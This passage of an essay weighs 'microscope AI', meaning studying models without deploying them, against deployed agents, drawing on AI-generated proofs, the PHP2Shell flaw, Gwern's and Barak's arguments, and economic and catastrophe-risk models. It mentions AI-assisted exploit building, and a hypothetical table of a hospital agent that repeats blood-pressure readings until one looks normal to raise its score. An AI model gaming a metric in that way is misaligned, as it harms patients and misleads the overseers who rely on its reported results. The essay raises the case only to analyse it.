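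AI systems can already get through the early stages of many ordinary research problems. Tao cites First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but never posted online. In the second round, four AI systems tried ten problems, and experts judged the answers for correctness and clarity. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced an answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Each problem required tens to hundreds of dollars of computing. The models were publicly available in May, so newer ones would probably do better.

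But better writing may not be enough. Tao points out that human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which help readers see where to slow down. An AI system may give routine and difficult steps the same polish, which makes a proof easy to read but hard to learn from. Tao expects AI to get better at exposition, but he thinks acceptance is inherently slow and authors and their tools can't complete it alone.

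Competition with AI can also make human proofs harder to digest. Dor Minzer of MIT had worked on questions related to the Unique Games Conjecture for seven years when he heard rumours of OpenAI's proof in September. He and two students then took three days to post a 95-page paper on a weaker result, noting that it wasn't yet in the form they wanted (Huxiu, *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文*, 2026). Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, reviewing and reorganising results.

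The field may also lose some of the people who could do this work. Noga Alon, who had solved dozens of Paul Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve them because there was no point once AI could do it (*Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). Others have found a new role. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and solves Erdős problems in his spare time, turns ideas from AI systems into simpler and more general proofs.

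### Four rules for managing the gap

Tao's rule of thumb is that people should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. In his view, a proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Heidari and Mohseni are more permissive. They accept that people will use results they don't understand, but want the scientific record to show which results those are.

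They call a finding verified if someone has checked it by methods that the scientific community accepts, such as replication or a formal proof. It becomes understood once members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. The Komlós conjecture qualifies as understood, while the Unique Games Conjecture, as far as anyone has shown, is only verified. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules:

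- Labelling: a paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- Dependence: an argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
- Building understanding: funders pay for the work of explaining verified findings, and institutions give credit for it.
- Priority: this work goes first to the high-stakes and much-relied-on findings mentioned earlier, and to those that affect decisions about what people should pursue.

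The second rule should be practical in mathematics, where authors have long labelled theorems whose proofs assume the Riemann hypothesis. Tracing every result that relies on an unexplained one may be harder in other fields.

The rules make people less likely to mistake a growing archive for growing understanding, but they don't make anyone learn faster, so they can't stop the backlog from growing. Heidari and Mohseni also note that AI companies aren't bound by the norms of the scientific community. They would like companies to release results openly with machine-checkable proofs and to fund efforts to understand them, but a company that wants to stay ahead has reasons to keep its results secret.

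### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have had to decide before whether to accept a proof that nobody could check by hand. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to check more cases than any person could, and mathematicians argued about whether this proved the theorem or merely showed it to be true.

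They eventually accepted the proof. Heidari and Mohseni think this was partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand both it and the program that checked the cases. The individual cases were the only part people couldn't work through themselves. With an AI-generated proof, people may not understand the strategy either.

The reception of Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem suggests that people can accept a result they only partly understand if they trust the checking. Proofs checked in Lean may be even easier to trust, because thousands of different proofs test the same version of Lean, whereas Appel and Haken's readers had to trust a program written for one theorem. But this precedent doesn't show that mathematicians will be satisfied with proofs whose main ideas nobody can state.

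### Who gains from early use?

For many purposes, people need only the statement of a theorem. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard method on a long list of optimisation problems. If a proof of the conjecture were checked in Lean, an engineer who trusts Lean could stop looking for a better general method without reading the proof. Heidari and Mohseni give similar examples from medicine. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still use lithium without fully understanding how it works.

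This favours a party that deploys its models, because it can use a verified result at once and explain it later, or leave the explanation to others. A party that only studies its models could still read proofs its rivals published, as everyone else did in October, but it would then depend on others to deploy their models and share the results.

Not every verified result is ready to use. OpenAI's release included a proof that computers can multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, in fewer steps than previously known when the matrices are large. According to Xie, the proof doesn't contain an algorithm. Someone would have to find one before any program ran faster, and even then it might be too complicated to help in practice. An AI system might find it, as Guo, Fang and Lu's system found a method for the Komlós problem.

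### Extending, correcting and contesting results

Understanding seems to help people build on a result. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points, and mathematicians published a streamlined version of the argument alongside the original. Others substantially improved the result within weeks. Four mathematicians then used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture, about sums and products of numbers.

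*Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions* (2026) describes the process in more detail. ChatGPT 6 Astra had refuted a conjecture about adding shortcuts to networks, but its proof was complicated and showed no clear general method. The researchers simplified the proof repeatedly until they had a general framework, which they used to write a short proof of a weaker result. They then gave the framework to Astra, which found a way to strengthen the result. The researchers also thought of two extensions, and AI drafted the proof of one.

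This is good evidence that human understanding can be productive, but the researchers used a deployed model at almost every step. Some evidence also suggests that a result can be extended with less human understanding. The extraction that Xie reports, carried out largely by AI, isolated a lemma from one of OpenAI's proofs about circuits. A follow-up manuscript uses the lemma to extend a result from circuits with three layers to circuits with any fixed number of layers.

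Tao gives a longer-term reason why understanding matters. Many applications of mathematics become feasible only after people have reworked a theory into its definitive form, and AI systems learned their mathematics from theories reworked in this way. If deployers stopped digesting results, their models might eventually have less to build on. But Tao doesn't show that AI systems couldn't do this reworking, and deployers can also employ mathematicians to do it.

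Mathematics may be the field in which human understanding matters least for correcting errors. Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts and repaired fourteen the next day because of sign errors. Aaronson wrote in November that several AI proofs had needed retracting, all of them without a Lean certificate. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, and Lean has had bugs, some of which allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Checking the statement and fixing Lean's bugs are much smaller jobs than understanding 17.4 million lines.

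No program can certify a blood test in this way. A trial can show that a test worked for certain patients, but not that it will work after a hospital changes its equipment. Doctors who know that the test depends on a protein ratio can ask whether the new machine measures those proteins differently. If they don't know what the test depends on, they may have to wait for errors to show up in patients.

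Patients may also want to contest a result. Unlike a theorem, a disease score might be used to refuse someone treatment, and that patient can reasonably ask for a reason that a doctor can defend. A hospital that relies on a verified but unexplained score can say how often the score has been right, but not why this patient's score was low. How much this disadvantages a deployer depends on whether patients, courts and regulators insist on an explanation.

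## Tasks that cannot wait for human understanding

The disadvantage of relying on human understanding depends on the task, especially on how much time each decision allows and how many decisions there are. A patient who questions a disease score may be able to wait a few weeks for an explanation, but a robot holding a glass of water has to correct its grip before the glass falls.

### Sorting tasks by time and number

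Let *t* be the time allowed for a decision and *n* the number of decisions in a year. Suppose a person who already has the necessary knowledge takes a time *m* to decide, and that people need a further time *u* to extract new knowledge from a model and learn it. Microscope AI can then serve a task if it meets three conditions:

- *t* is longer than *m*, so a person can decide in time.
- *n* × *m* is small enough that somebody can afford the staff.
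- *t* is longer than *u* + *m* if the decision depends on something people don't yet know.

A full-time worker has about 100,000 working minutes a year. If each decision takes five minutes, a million decisions a year would take 50 people, which a large company could afford, but a billion would take 50,000 people.

| Time per decision | Few decisions | Many decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Stopping a failing machine | Moving a robot's fingers |
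| Hours to days | Taking a website offline | Updating every vulnerable server |
| Weeks to months | Choosing a drug to test in an epidemic | Reading a country's routine scans |
| Years | Setting a company's strategy | Inspecting a country's bridges |

Microscope AI has its best chance at the bottom left of the table and its worst at the top right.

### Which jobs Hubinger thought suitable

The table fits Hubinger's view that microscope AI is better suited to a few important decisions than to physical control or many small decisions. In 2020, he gave AI research and the work of chief executives as examples of suitable jobs. If a job depends on a few important decisions, keeping a person in charge is only a small disadvantage, and improving that person's knowledge might be enough to compete with deployed AI.

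The example of AI research is less convincing now than it once was. Heidari and Mohseni note that AI systems now generate hypotheses, run analyses and write papers, and they cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* on automating AI research from end to end. Much of this work has always consisted of small choices rather than big-picture ones. Suppose a team chooses a new research direction twice a year, each direction leads to 200 experiments, and each experiment involves 20 small choices, such as which setting to change or how to fix a bug. The team then makes 8,000 small choices a year and two large ones.

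A study-only laboratory has to pay people to make all 8,000 decisions, while its rivals can hand most of them to agents. If the agents also finish experiments sooner, the large decisions come up more often and people have less time to think about each one. Human understanding may still be enough for choosing what to investigate, but AI research as a whole is no longer a safe example of a task where it is enough.

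Hubinger adds that customers might pay a premium for human decisions, perhaps because people find it easier to negotiate or work with other people. Heidari and Mohseni give a deeper reason to want human decisions. They argue that even if an AI system could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They think the same is true of deciding which scientific questions matter.

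These are good reasons to keep people in charge, but they don't favour microscope AI over other tools. A chief executive who asks a deployed model for advice is still a human decision-maker and can charge the same premium.

### Robot control: milliseconds

Suppose a robot adjusts its grip on a glass 500 times a second, or once every 2 milliseconds. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, so a robot that waited for a person to react would miss about 125 adjustments, however much that person knew about glasses.

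But an engineer can work out a rule beforehand. If two fingers press on opposite sides of the glass, each with force *N*, friction will hold it up as long as

2*μN* ≥ *Mg*

Here *M* is the mass of the glass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* measures how well the fingers grip the surface. A 0.3 kg glass with a *μ* of 0.5 needs about 2.9 newtons from each finger. If the glass is wet and *μ* falls to 0.25, each finger must apply about 5.9 newtons. The engineer can use this formula in a small program that tightens the grip when the glass starts to slip, and the robot can then hold the glass without relying on a model or a person.

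Taking a ripe tomato out of a full shopping bag is harder for a robot, because the objects are soft and it can't see everything it touches. A trained network might manage by using many small regularities. If so, people who studied the network might understand some of them but never find rules that work as well as the network, much as meteorologists' equations often predict the weather less accurately than trained models.

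### A leaked software flaw: hours to days

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. In October 2026, news spread of two PHP flaws that could let an attacker run malicious code on a web server without logging in. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers had found the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in 2024 but couldn't exploit them, so nobody fixed them. Earlier in 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to help build working exploits. The team told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. Months of confidential work followed to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on 21 October.

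Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that the flaws leaked a day early. According to Amazon's account, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, one of the company's decoy servers had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. The earliest example exploit that Amazon found on release day dated from about 02:00 UTC, 12 hours before the patches were due. By 08:00 there had been more attempts, apparently from several attackers, but Amazon couldn't tell whether any would have worked on a real system.

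Twelve hours is very little time to extract a new idea from a model, test it and teach it to the people who run websites, but in this case they didn't need one. Large hosts could install a fix that others had already prepared, and DreamHost reported updating its entire network. Some administrators could switch off the features involved in the attack, although a PHP developer warned that only patching would solve the problem. Others took their sites offline, which gives them more time and requires no understanding of the flaw, but a shop that does this loses online sales until its site is back.

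The number of attacks was a separate problem. The day after the release, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reported that attempts ran into the millions. People can decide how to protect a server over several hours, but software has to accept or block each request almost instantly. After a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, came to light in July 2026, the security firm Patchstack blocked more than 65,000 attempts within days, according to *Ninety minutes* (Jong, 2026). Reviewing each for five minutes would have taken people about 5,400 hours.

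PHP2Shell did less damage than many had feared. One security firm had counted at least six successful attacks by 29 October, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Another firm's report, *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (Dream Research, 2026), describes a more serious campaign, apparently AI-assisted, that took over servers in four countries. Whittaker says the confidential preparation helped avert mass attacks, but so did luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted.

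So the episode is weak evidence that human defenders are too slow. They met a deadline of hours because a few people had spent months preparing, but those people had relied on deployed AI. Calif used it to build the exploits that prompted the fixes, and Dream Research used its own AI product to find the campaign against the 25 servers. In the WordPress case, Securonix reports that a researcher found the flaw and completed the exploit using just over ten hours of model time, which cost about $25. The researcher thought no human could have done it that quickly without AI. A study-only party would have to find such flaws more slowly or wait for others to report them.

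### An epidemic: weeks to months

Treating a new viral disease allows more time and involves fewer but larger decisions, such as which drug to test first. Having fewer decisions should suit microscope AI, but people may need to learn something new about the virus while it spreads.

Suppose a virus is causing 1,000 new infections a week, a number that doubles every two weeks, when a model ranks an existing drug as the most promising treatment. A health service that deploys the model starts a ten-week trial the same day. While the trial runs, its researchers investigate why the drug might work. A party that only studies the model can't act on the ranking, so it spends six weeks studying the model's internals, learns that the virus depends on a protein the drug blocks, and then runs the same trial.

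| Party | Trial ends | New infections per week by then |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys the model | Week 10 | 32,000 |
| Only studies it | Week 16 | 256,000 |

The six-week delay means eight times as many people are catching the disease each week when the treatment becomes available. The real difference would probably be smaller, because epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid each other. The study-only party might also discover that the model had ranked the drug highly for a bad reason, and avoid a useless trial. But the deploying party could test several drugs at once and would need only one to work.

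Both parties run a trial and may end up understanding the drug, but the study-only party takes longer because it has to understand something before it can choose what to test.

### Preparing understanding in advance

People who favour microscope AI could reply that researchers can study models before an emergency and build what they learn into ordinary software, procedures or drugs, which then work quickly without the model. The gripping program is one example. A drug that blocks a protein shared by a family of viruses would be another, since doctors could have it ready before the next virus in that family appeared.

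The PHP patches also worked this way. A few people had to understand the flaws, but a host could install the fix without knowing anything about them. During the WordPress emergency in July, its developers went further and turned on forced automatic updates where they could, as the security firm ELLIO describes, so many site owners had no decision to make.

How well preparation works depends on how often the problem changes. Suppose it changes every *L* days, and people need *u* days to understand each change and build a response. If *u* is less than *L*, they have a working response for a share of the time equal to

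1 − *u*/*L*

If *u* is greater than *L*, each response is out of date before it is ready. In the table below, a study-only party needs 20 days and a rival with deployed models needs three.

| Problem changes every | Study-only party protected | Rival protected |
|---|---|---|
| 600 days | 97% of the time | 99.5% |
| 30 days | 33% | 90% |
| 10 days | 0% | 70% |

For a stable problem, such as gripping a glass, the study-only party loses almost nothing by waiting to understand it. But in security, attackers change their methods because defenders have responded. They can also compare a program before and after a patch to work out which hole it closed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. In July, attacks on WordPress began roughly 90 minutes after the patch, according to University of Texas RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). ELLIO detected its first probe the next morning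 and mass exploitation about 16 hours after that.

About a month after the October patches for PHP, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a new flaw that reopened the route. The attackers behind the 25 compromised servers had also adapted their exploit to particular firewall software and combined it with a separate flaw in Linux. A fix also protects only the servers where someone installs it, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) noted that many were running outdated versions of PHP.

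Preparation also requires people to guess which knowledge they will need. In 2024, researchers knew about the PHP bugs but misjudged the danger. The security firm Quarkslab spent two months that year auditing PHP's source code, but it concentrated on the most critical parts because the budget was limited, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). Similarly, a stockpile of drugs for one family of viruses may be useless against a virus from another.

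A rival can make the same preparations, and it can also ask its models what to do when something happens that neither party foresaw.

### The urgent-need track

Heidari and Mohseni argue for keeping science within human understanding, but they make an exception for some emergencies. Doctors don't need the exception to use a drug that has worked in trials before anyone can explain it, since the usual rules already allow that. The exception, which they call an urgent-need track, is for cases where the research itself should skip the work of understanding. For example, scientists might let AI carry out an investigation and interpret the results entirely by itself because a faster answer would save many lives. They set four conditions:

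- The stakes are exceptional.
- The people with a stake in the research, or their legitimate representatives, decide through a democratic process to suspend the requirement for understanding.
- They disclose the suspension.
- Researchers give the results priority for later understanding.

Accountable people must also keep control of which questions matter and what the findings mean for human goals. If an AI system's analysis during an epidemic showed that a drug saves many older patients but harms a few children, people would still have to decide who should receive it.

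A parliament might be able to approve such a suspension in the weeks available during an epidemic, but not in the 12 hours between the earliest PHP2Shell exploit that Amazon found on release day and the scheduled release of the patches. For software emergencies, it would have to agree on rules in advance, including who may invoke them and when they expire.

Heidari and Mohseni defend the track by arguing that people will sometimes put speed before understanding anyway, and should do so openly. They concede that putting speed first may be right in extreme emergencies, even for how scientists do research. They also accept that explaining results that already work takes resources away from finding new ones, but argue that it keeps people able to notice and correct failures, and to repair or replace the systems they depend on.

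A study-only party can't use this track without breaking its commitment, because letting AI do the research is deployment. If it made an exception, it would be relying on its model for the first time during a crisis. It could prepare by testing the model on past epidemics without acting on the answers, but its staff would have no experience of using the model when lives depended on it, while a rival's staff might have years of it.

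## The economic cost of leaving every action to people

Emergencies are rare, so most of the cost of keeping AI from acting would come from ordinary work such as driving, bookkeeping and routine experiments. Nobody seems to have estimated this cost for microscope AI. The closest arguments and models compare agents with AI tools, which give people answers to use but never act themselves.

### Why users might prefer agents

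In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern's argument about economic value has four steps:

1. People want outcomes, not advice.
2. A person with a tool has to turn its advice into an outcome, which takes time and allows mistakes.
3. As AI improves, the person contributes less and eventually does more harm than good.
4. In markets and wars, people who let agents act will therefore beat people who don't.

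An investor would rather have the money than an excellent stock tip, and a traveller would rather arrive than read directions. Gwern's best evidence for the third step is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human errors, even misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare openings. So involving people can worsen results as well as delay them.

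But chess is an easy case because every game has a clear result, so players could see when human help stopped being useful. A hospital can't replay an operation to find out whether the surgeon should have overruled the software. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may delay the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to use them to continue.

### Why agents might also learn faster

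Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools. A learner gains much more from some data than from others, and choosing data, computations or experiments is a kind of action, so the best learners will be agents.

Suppose everyone whose level of some protein exceeds a threshold develops a disease, and the threshold lies between 0 and 1. A researcher who tests random samples needs roughly 1,000 to locate the threshold to within 0.001, while one who can choose samples needs only ten, because testing the middle of the remaining range halves it each time. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind, as well as the history of AlphaGo. AlphaGo's networks reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, but they became superhuman only after playing against themselves and exploring positions that no human game contained.

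Agents should have the greatest advantage where success is rare. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a predictor trained on a record of its movements learns very little about gripping. An agent can repeat its most promising attempt and improve on it. Gwern admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

However, Gwern uses "action" very broadly. The term includes attention, the mechanism by which a network concentrates on certain parts of its input, and ordinary language models use attention without doing anything in the world. A study-only laboratory could also let its training software choose the data, or let a model play against itself in a simulation. AlphaZero learned that way, and Schut and colleagues were still able to teach some of its ideas to grandmasters. The laboratory would lose the ability to learn from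 real customers, robots and experiments. It would also have to relax Hubinger's rule against studying models that search for the best action, since AlphaZero does this.

### Can an agent always imitate a tool?

Gwern offers a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to communicate and take no other action, and it can do better where acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act and must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile.

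The proof also needs an assumption that Gwern doesn't list, which is that the agent never misuses its extra options. Having more options can't hurt someone who picks the best one by their own standards. But an agent picks by whatever standard its training gave it. Suppose a hospital scores its software by how many patients have normal blood pressure readings:

| Option | Available to | Score | Benefit to patients |
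|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a treatment | Tool and agent | 60 | 60 |
| Adjust each patient's dose daily | Agent only | 80 | 80 |
| Repeat each reading until one looks normal | Agent only | 95 | 10 |

The tool provides a benefit of 60. An agent that maximises the score repeats the readings and provides only 10, even though it had a better option than any available to the tool. Suppose the hospital doesn't know which kind of agent it has, and let *q* be the chance that the agent misuses its options. The agent is the better choice on average only if 20(1 − *q*) is greater than 50*q*, so *q* must be below about 29%.

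*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar threshold for a whole economy. Deploying agents multiplies output if people can verify enough of what the agents do. Otherwise, the agents pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want and use up more resources than they return. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield (2025) warns economists against simply relabelling the people in their models as AI agents, because the way developers build agents can make them behave differently than theory predicts.

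Gwern gives the example of YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted which video people would watch next with one trained to maximise a longer-term reward. One of the new system's developers called it YouTube's biggest launch improvement in two years, and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". This supports Gwern's claim that agents are worth more to the companies that own them, but it is less clear whether the users were better off.

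Tools can do harm too. Gwern points out that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its advice before following it. Microscope AI offers better protection against this because it gives no advice.

### Barak's forklift

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak questions whether intelligence has to come from agency. He compares intelligence to physical strength. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry 300 kg for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak can't, but when he drives a forklift he is stronger than she is. In the same way, a large model can supply intelligence to whoever uses it without having goals of its own.

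As evidence, Barak estimates that developers used 99.9% of GPT-3.5's training compute to teach the model to predict how a text continues, and the rest to turn that predictor into a chatbot. Barak also thinks that training on this scale would be impossible if the model had to act and wait for a reward at every step.

Barak concedes, however, that agents are useful and people will build them, that tools alone won't bring the same economic benefits, and that people needn't always stay in the loop. He also accepts that developers can turn a predictor into an agent with a little extra training or even just a prompt. So Barak disputes Gwern's claim about intelligence but says little against the one about value.

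The share of computing is also an imperfect measure of where a model's abilities come from, since a small amount of further training might add a lot. The estimate dates from 2023, and developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from rewards.

If Barak is even roughly right, researchers who study a pure predictor don't have to use a much weaker model than their rivals do. That helps with training competitiveness but not with performance, because people limited to microscope AI can inspect the model and learn how it works but still have to do each task themselves.

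### How RAND modelled tools and agents

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has tried to estimate the difference. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two imaginary economies. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace them completely, and agents can create more agents.

Both worlds produce goods by combining capital with labour:

- Tool World: *Y* = *K*ᵅ(*AL*)¹⁻ᵅ
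- Agent World: *Y* = *K*ᵅ(*A*(*L* + *ωN*))¹⁻ᵅ

*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology, and *L* is the number of human workers. *N* is the number of AI agents, each of which does the work of *ω* people, where *ω* is between 1 and 10. Sytsma sets α, which measures the importance of capital, at 0.35. If agents supplied twice as much labour as people, total labour would triple, and output would roughly double even without more machines.

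Technology improves through research, which becomes harder as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, each AI researcher is as productive as 1 to 20 human researchers, and the number of AI researchers isn't limited by the human population.

The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy owns and how many agents each unit of hardware can run. Agents raise output, and some of that output buys hardware to run more agents. Hardware also gets 15% cheaper every year, until it costs 1% of its 2025 price. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, falling prices can make the number of agents grow faster than the stock of hardware.

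### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges.

| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 its economy is 3.6 times as large. The report also gives the figure as three times and nearly four times, but 3.6 matches the 3.55 in its table of results.

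Even that is an average, not the result of a typical run. An economy that grew 5.8% a year for 20 years would end up only 2.1 times as large as one that grew 2.0%. With the median growth rates, the ratio is about 1.65. The average is higher because growth is explosive in a few runs, and in some of them Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger.

To find out which variables most affect the gap, Sytsma used the same scrambling method that Breiman applied to the hepatitis records. The most important was the number of agents that a unit of hardware can run, followed by the share of output invested in hardware and the productivity of AI researchers. Sytsma classes the ranges for all three as either weakly grounded or highly speculative. The range for agents per unit of hardware spans a factor of 1,000.

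The gains also depend on agents making up nearly all researchers. When they make up less than a quarter, growth is only slightly faster than in Tool World. When they make up more than 90%, the report variously gives the growth advantage by 2045 as 15, 25 and 30 percentage points a year. In most runs, Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to pull clearly ahead, so a country that refused agents might lose little in the first decade.

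Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, but only by 0.1 percentage points a year on average. In these runs, Agent World had little hardware and its agents were inefficient. This result seems to contradict Gwern's proof, since an economy with agents could always use its AI as a tool instead. The likely explanation is that Sytsma's equations don't give human researchers in Agent World the boost from tools. If they did, these exceptions might disappear.

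### What carries over to microscope AI

Tool World is still more permissive than microscope AI, because its researchers can use a model's answers. An economy limited to microscope AI would presumably fall between Tool World and the economy with no AI. In 2045 those two differ by only 3%, so on Sytsma's figures nearly all the loss comes from giving up agents rather than answers.

That result is hard to believe, and it comes from the model's assumption that tools help researchers but have no direct effect on production. If an accountant uses a language model to finish a report in half the time, the model doesn't count the time saved. Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% across a range of jobs, but applies them only to research. If tools made every worker in Tool World 30% more productive, output there would rise by about 19% even without more capital. The gap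 with Agent World would shrink from a factor of 3.55 to about 3, and the gap between tools and microscope AI would become much wider.

Sytsma also builds the main conclusion into the model. The human population largely limits growth in Tool World, while Agent World can manufacture workers, so Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth "unsurprising". The simulations help show how large the gap might be if these assumptions hold, but they aren't evidence that people are the bottleneck. They also leave out the ordinary software that a study-only party could write from what it learns.

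The assumption that agents can replace people in every task matters just as much. Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, instead model production as a chain with weak links, where the tasks that improve most slowly hold back the rest. For instance, software makes up about 2% of US output, so in such a model even unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports Jones and Tonetti's estimate that AI will raise output by about 4% by 2040. If they are right, leaving actions to people would cost far less over that period than Sytsma's averages suggest.

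Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to annual growth. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found forecasts for the next decade ranging from 0.1% to 30%. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, question whether growth is the right measure. They argue that developing advanced AI in pursuit of growth worsens social, environmental and existential risks, and would favour building tools that increase people's autonomy rather than building agents.

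### Adding a risk of catastrophe

Sytsma assumes that agents are safe, so the simulations measure only the benefits of deploying them. Suppose agents have some chance of causing a catastrophe that reduces output to zero. Someone who cared only about average output in 2045 would still choose agents unless that chance exceeded 1 − 1/3.55, or 72%. Few people would accept that gamble, because being several times richer doesn't make up for a large chance of dying.

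Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, takes this into account. In one of his models, society can adopt an AI that raises growth permanently but has a one-time probability δ of killing everyone. It should adopt the AI only if

*U*₀ < (1 − δ)*U*₁

where *U*₀ is total expected wellbeing without the AI and *U*₁ is total wellbeing with it if everyone survives. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much.

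Jones calculated the highest acceptable risk for an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The last column below applies his formula to Sytsma's average growth rates, 2.0% for Tool World and 5.8% for Agent World.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, 10% growth | Highest acceptable risk, 5.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 21% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

At a risk aversion of 2, for example, *U*₀ is 325 and *U*₁ is 337.2 in the formula's units, so 1 − 325/337.2 is 3.6%. Agents make the economy much larger in the long run but raise wellbeing by less than 4%, so even a small risk of extinction cancels the gain. The figures in the last column are somewhat too high for a 20-year boom because Jones assumes the faster growth lasts forever.

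Sytsma reaches a similar conclusion by estimating how much extra value, in safety or anything else, Tool World would have to provide to make up for its slower growth until 2045. The estimate is between 1.2 and 2.8 times the annual output of 2025, depending on risk aversion, which Sytsma considers a fairly low bar. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, slightly more than a year's output per person in the United States. At that value, Tool World would be the better choice if agents raised the risk of extinction by more than about 1 to 2.5 percentage points. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, Sytsma's estimate would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times annual output, and the threshold for added risk would rise to roughly 2 to 7 percentage points.

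Better health could change these results. If the AI in Jones's model also halved death rates, the acceptable risk at 10% growth and a risk aversion of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. This is because longer lives make up for the risk of death in a way that extra consumption can't. But this favours agents only to the extent that they save lives that tools or microscope AI wouldn't, so a study-only party has a strong reason to concentrate on medicine.

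The harm might also come before the benefits. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth accelerates only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, whereas an attacker needs to break only one. Someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system long before AI transforms the economy.

### When only one side holds back

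These comparisons assume that one decision-maker chooses for everyone. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and fall partly on people other than the adopters. Adopters have less reason to wait than society as a whole because they don't bear all of the harm.

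Suppose two countries can each deploy agents, and each would add a 2% risk of killing everyone in both. With a risk aversion of 2, each country would accept the added 2% for the extra growth, whatever the other does. But if both deploy, the total risk is almost 4%, above the 3.6% threshold, and both are worse off than if neither had. A country that refuses alone gives up all the growth and still faces its rival's 2%.

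A study-only country might also fall permanently behind. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies, again assuming that agents are safe. In some simulations, the follower catches up as technology spreads. In others, the leader learns from deploying its AI, uses what it learns to improve the technology, and reinvests the profits in hardware. The gap can then keep widening even if agents are no more productive than people and AI doesn't directly speed up its own development. The follower does much better if it responds while the gap is still small. A study-only country could invest in hardware too, but it wouldn't get the experience or profits that come from using its models.

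## Whether a laboratory could live by studying its models

A country can tolerate slow growth for years, but a laboratory has to pay its staff and computing bills every month. If it never deployed its models, it would have to earn its income from what it learned by studying them or find someone to fund the research.

### What a frontier laboratory spends and earns

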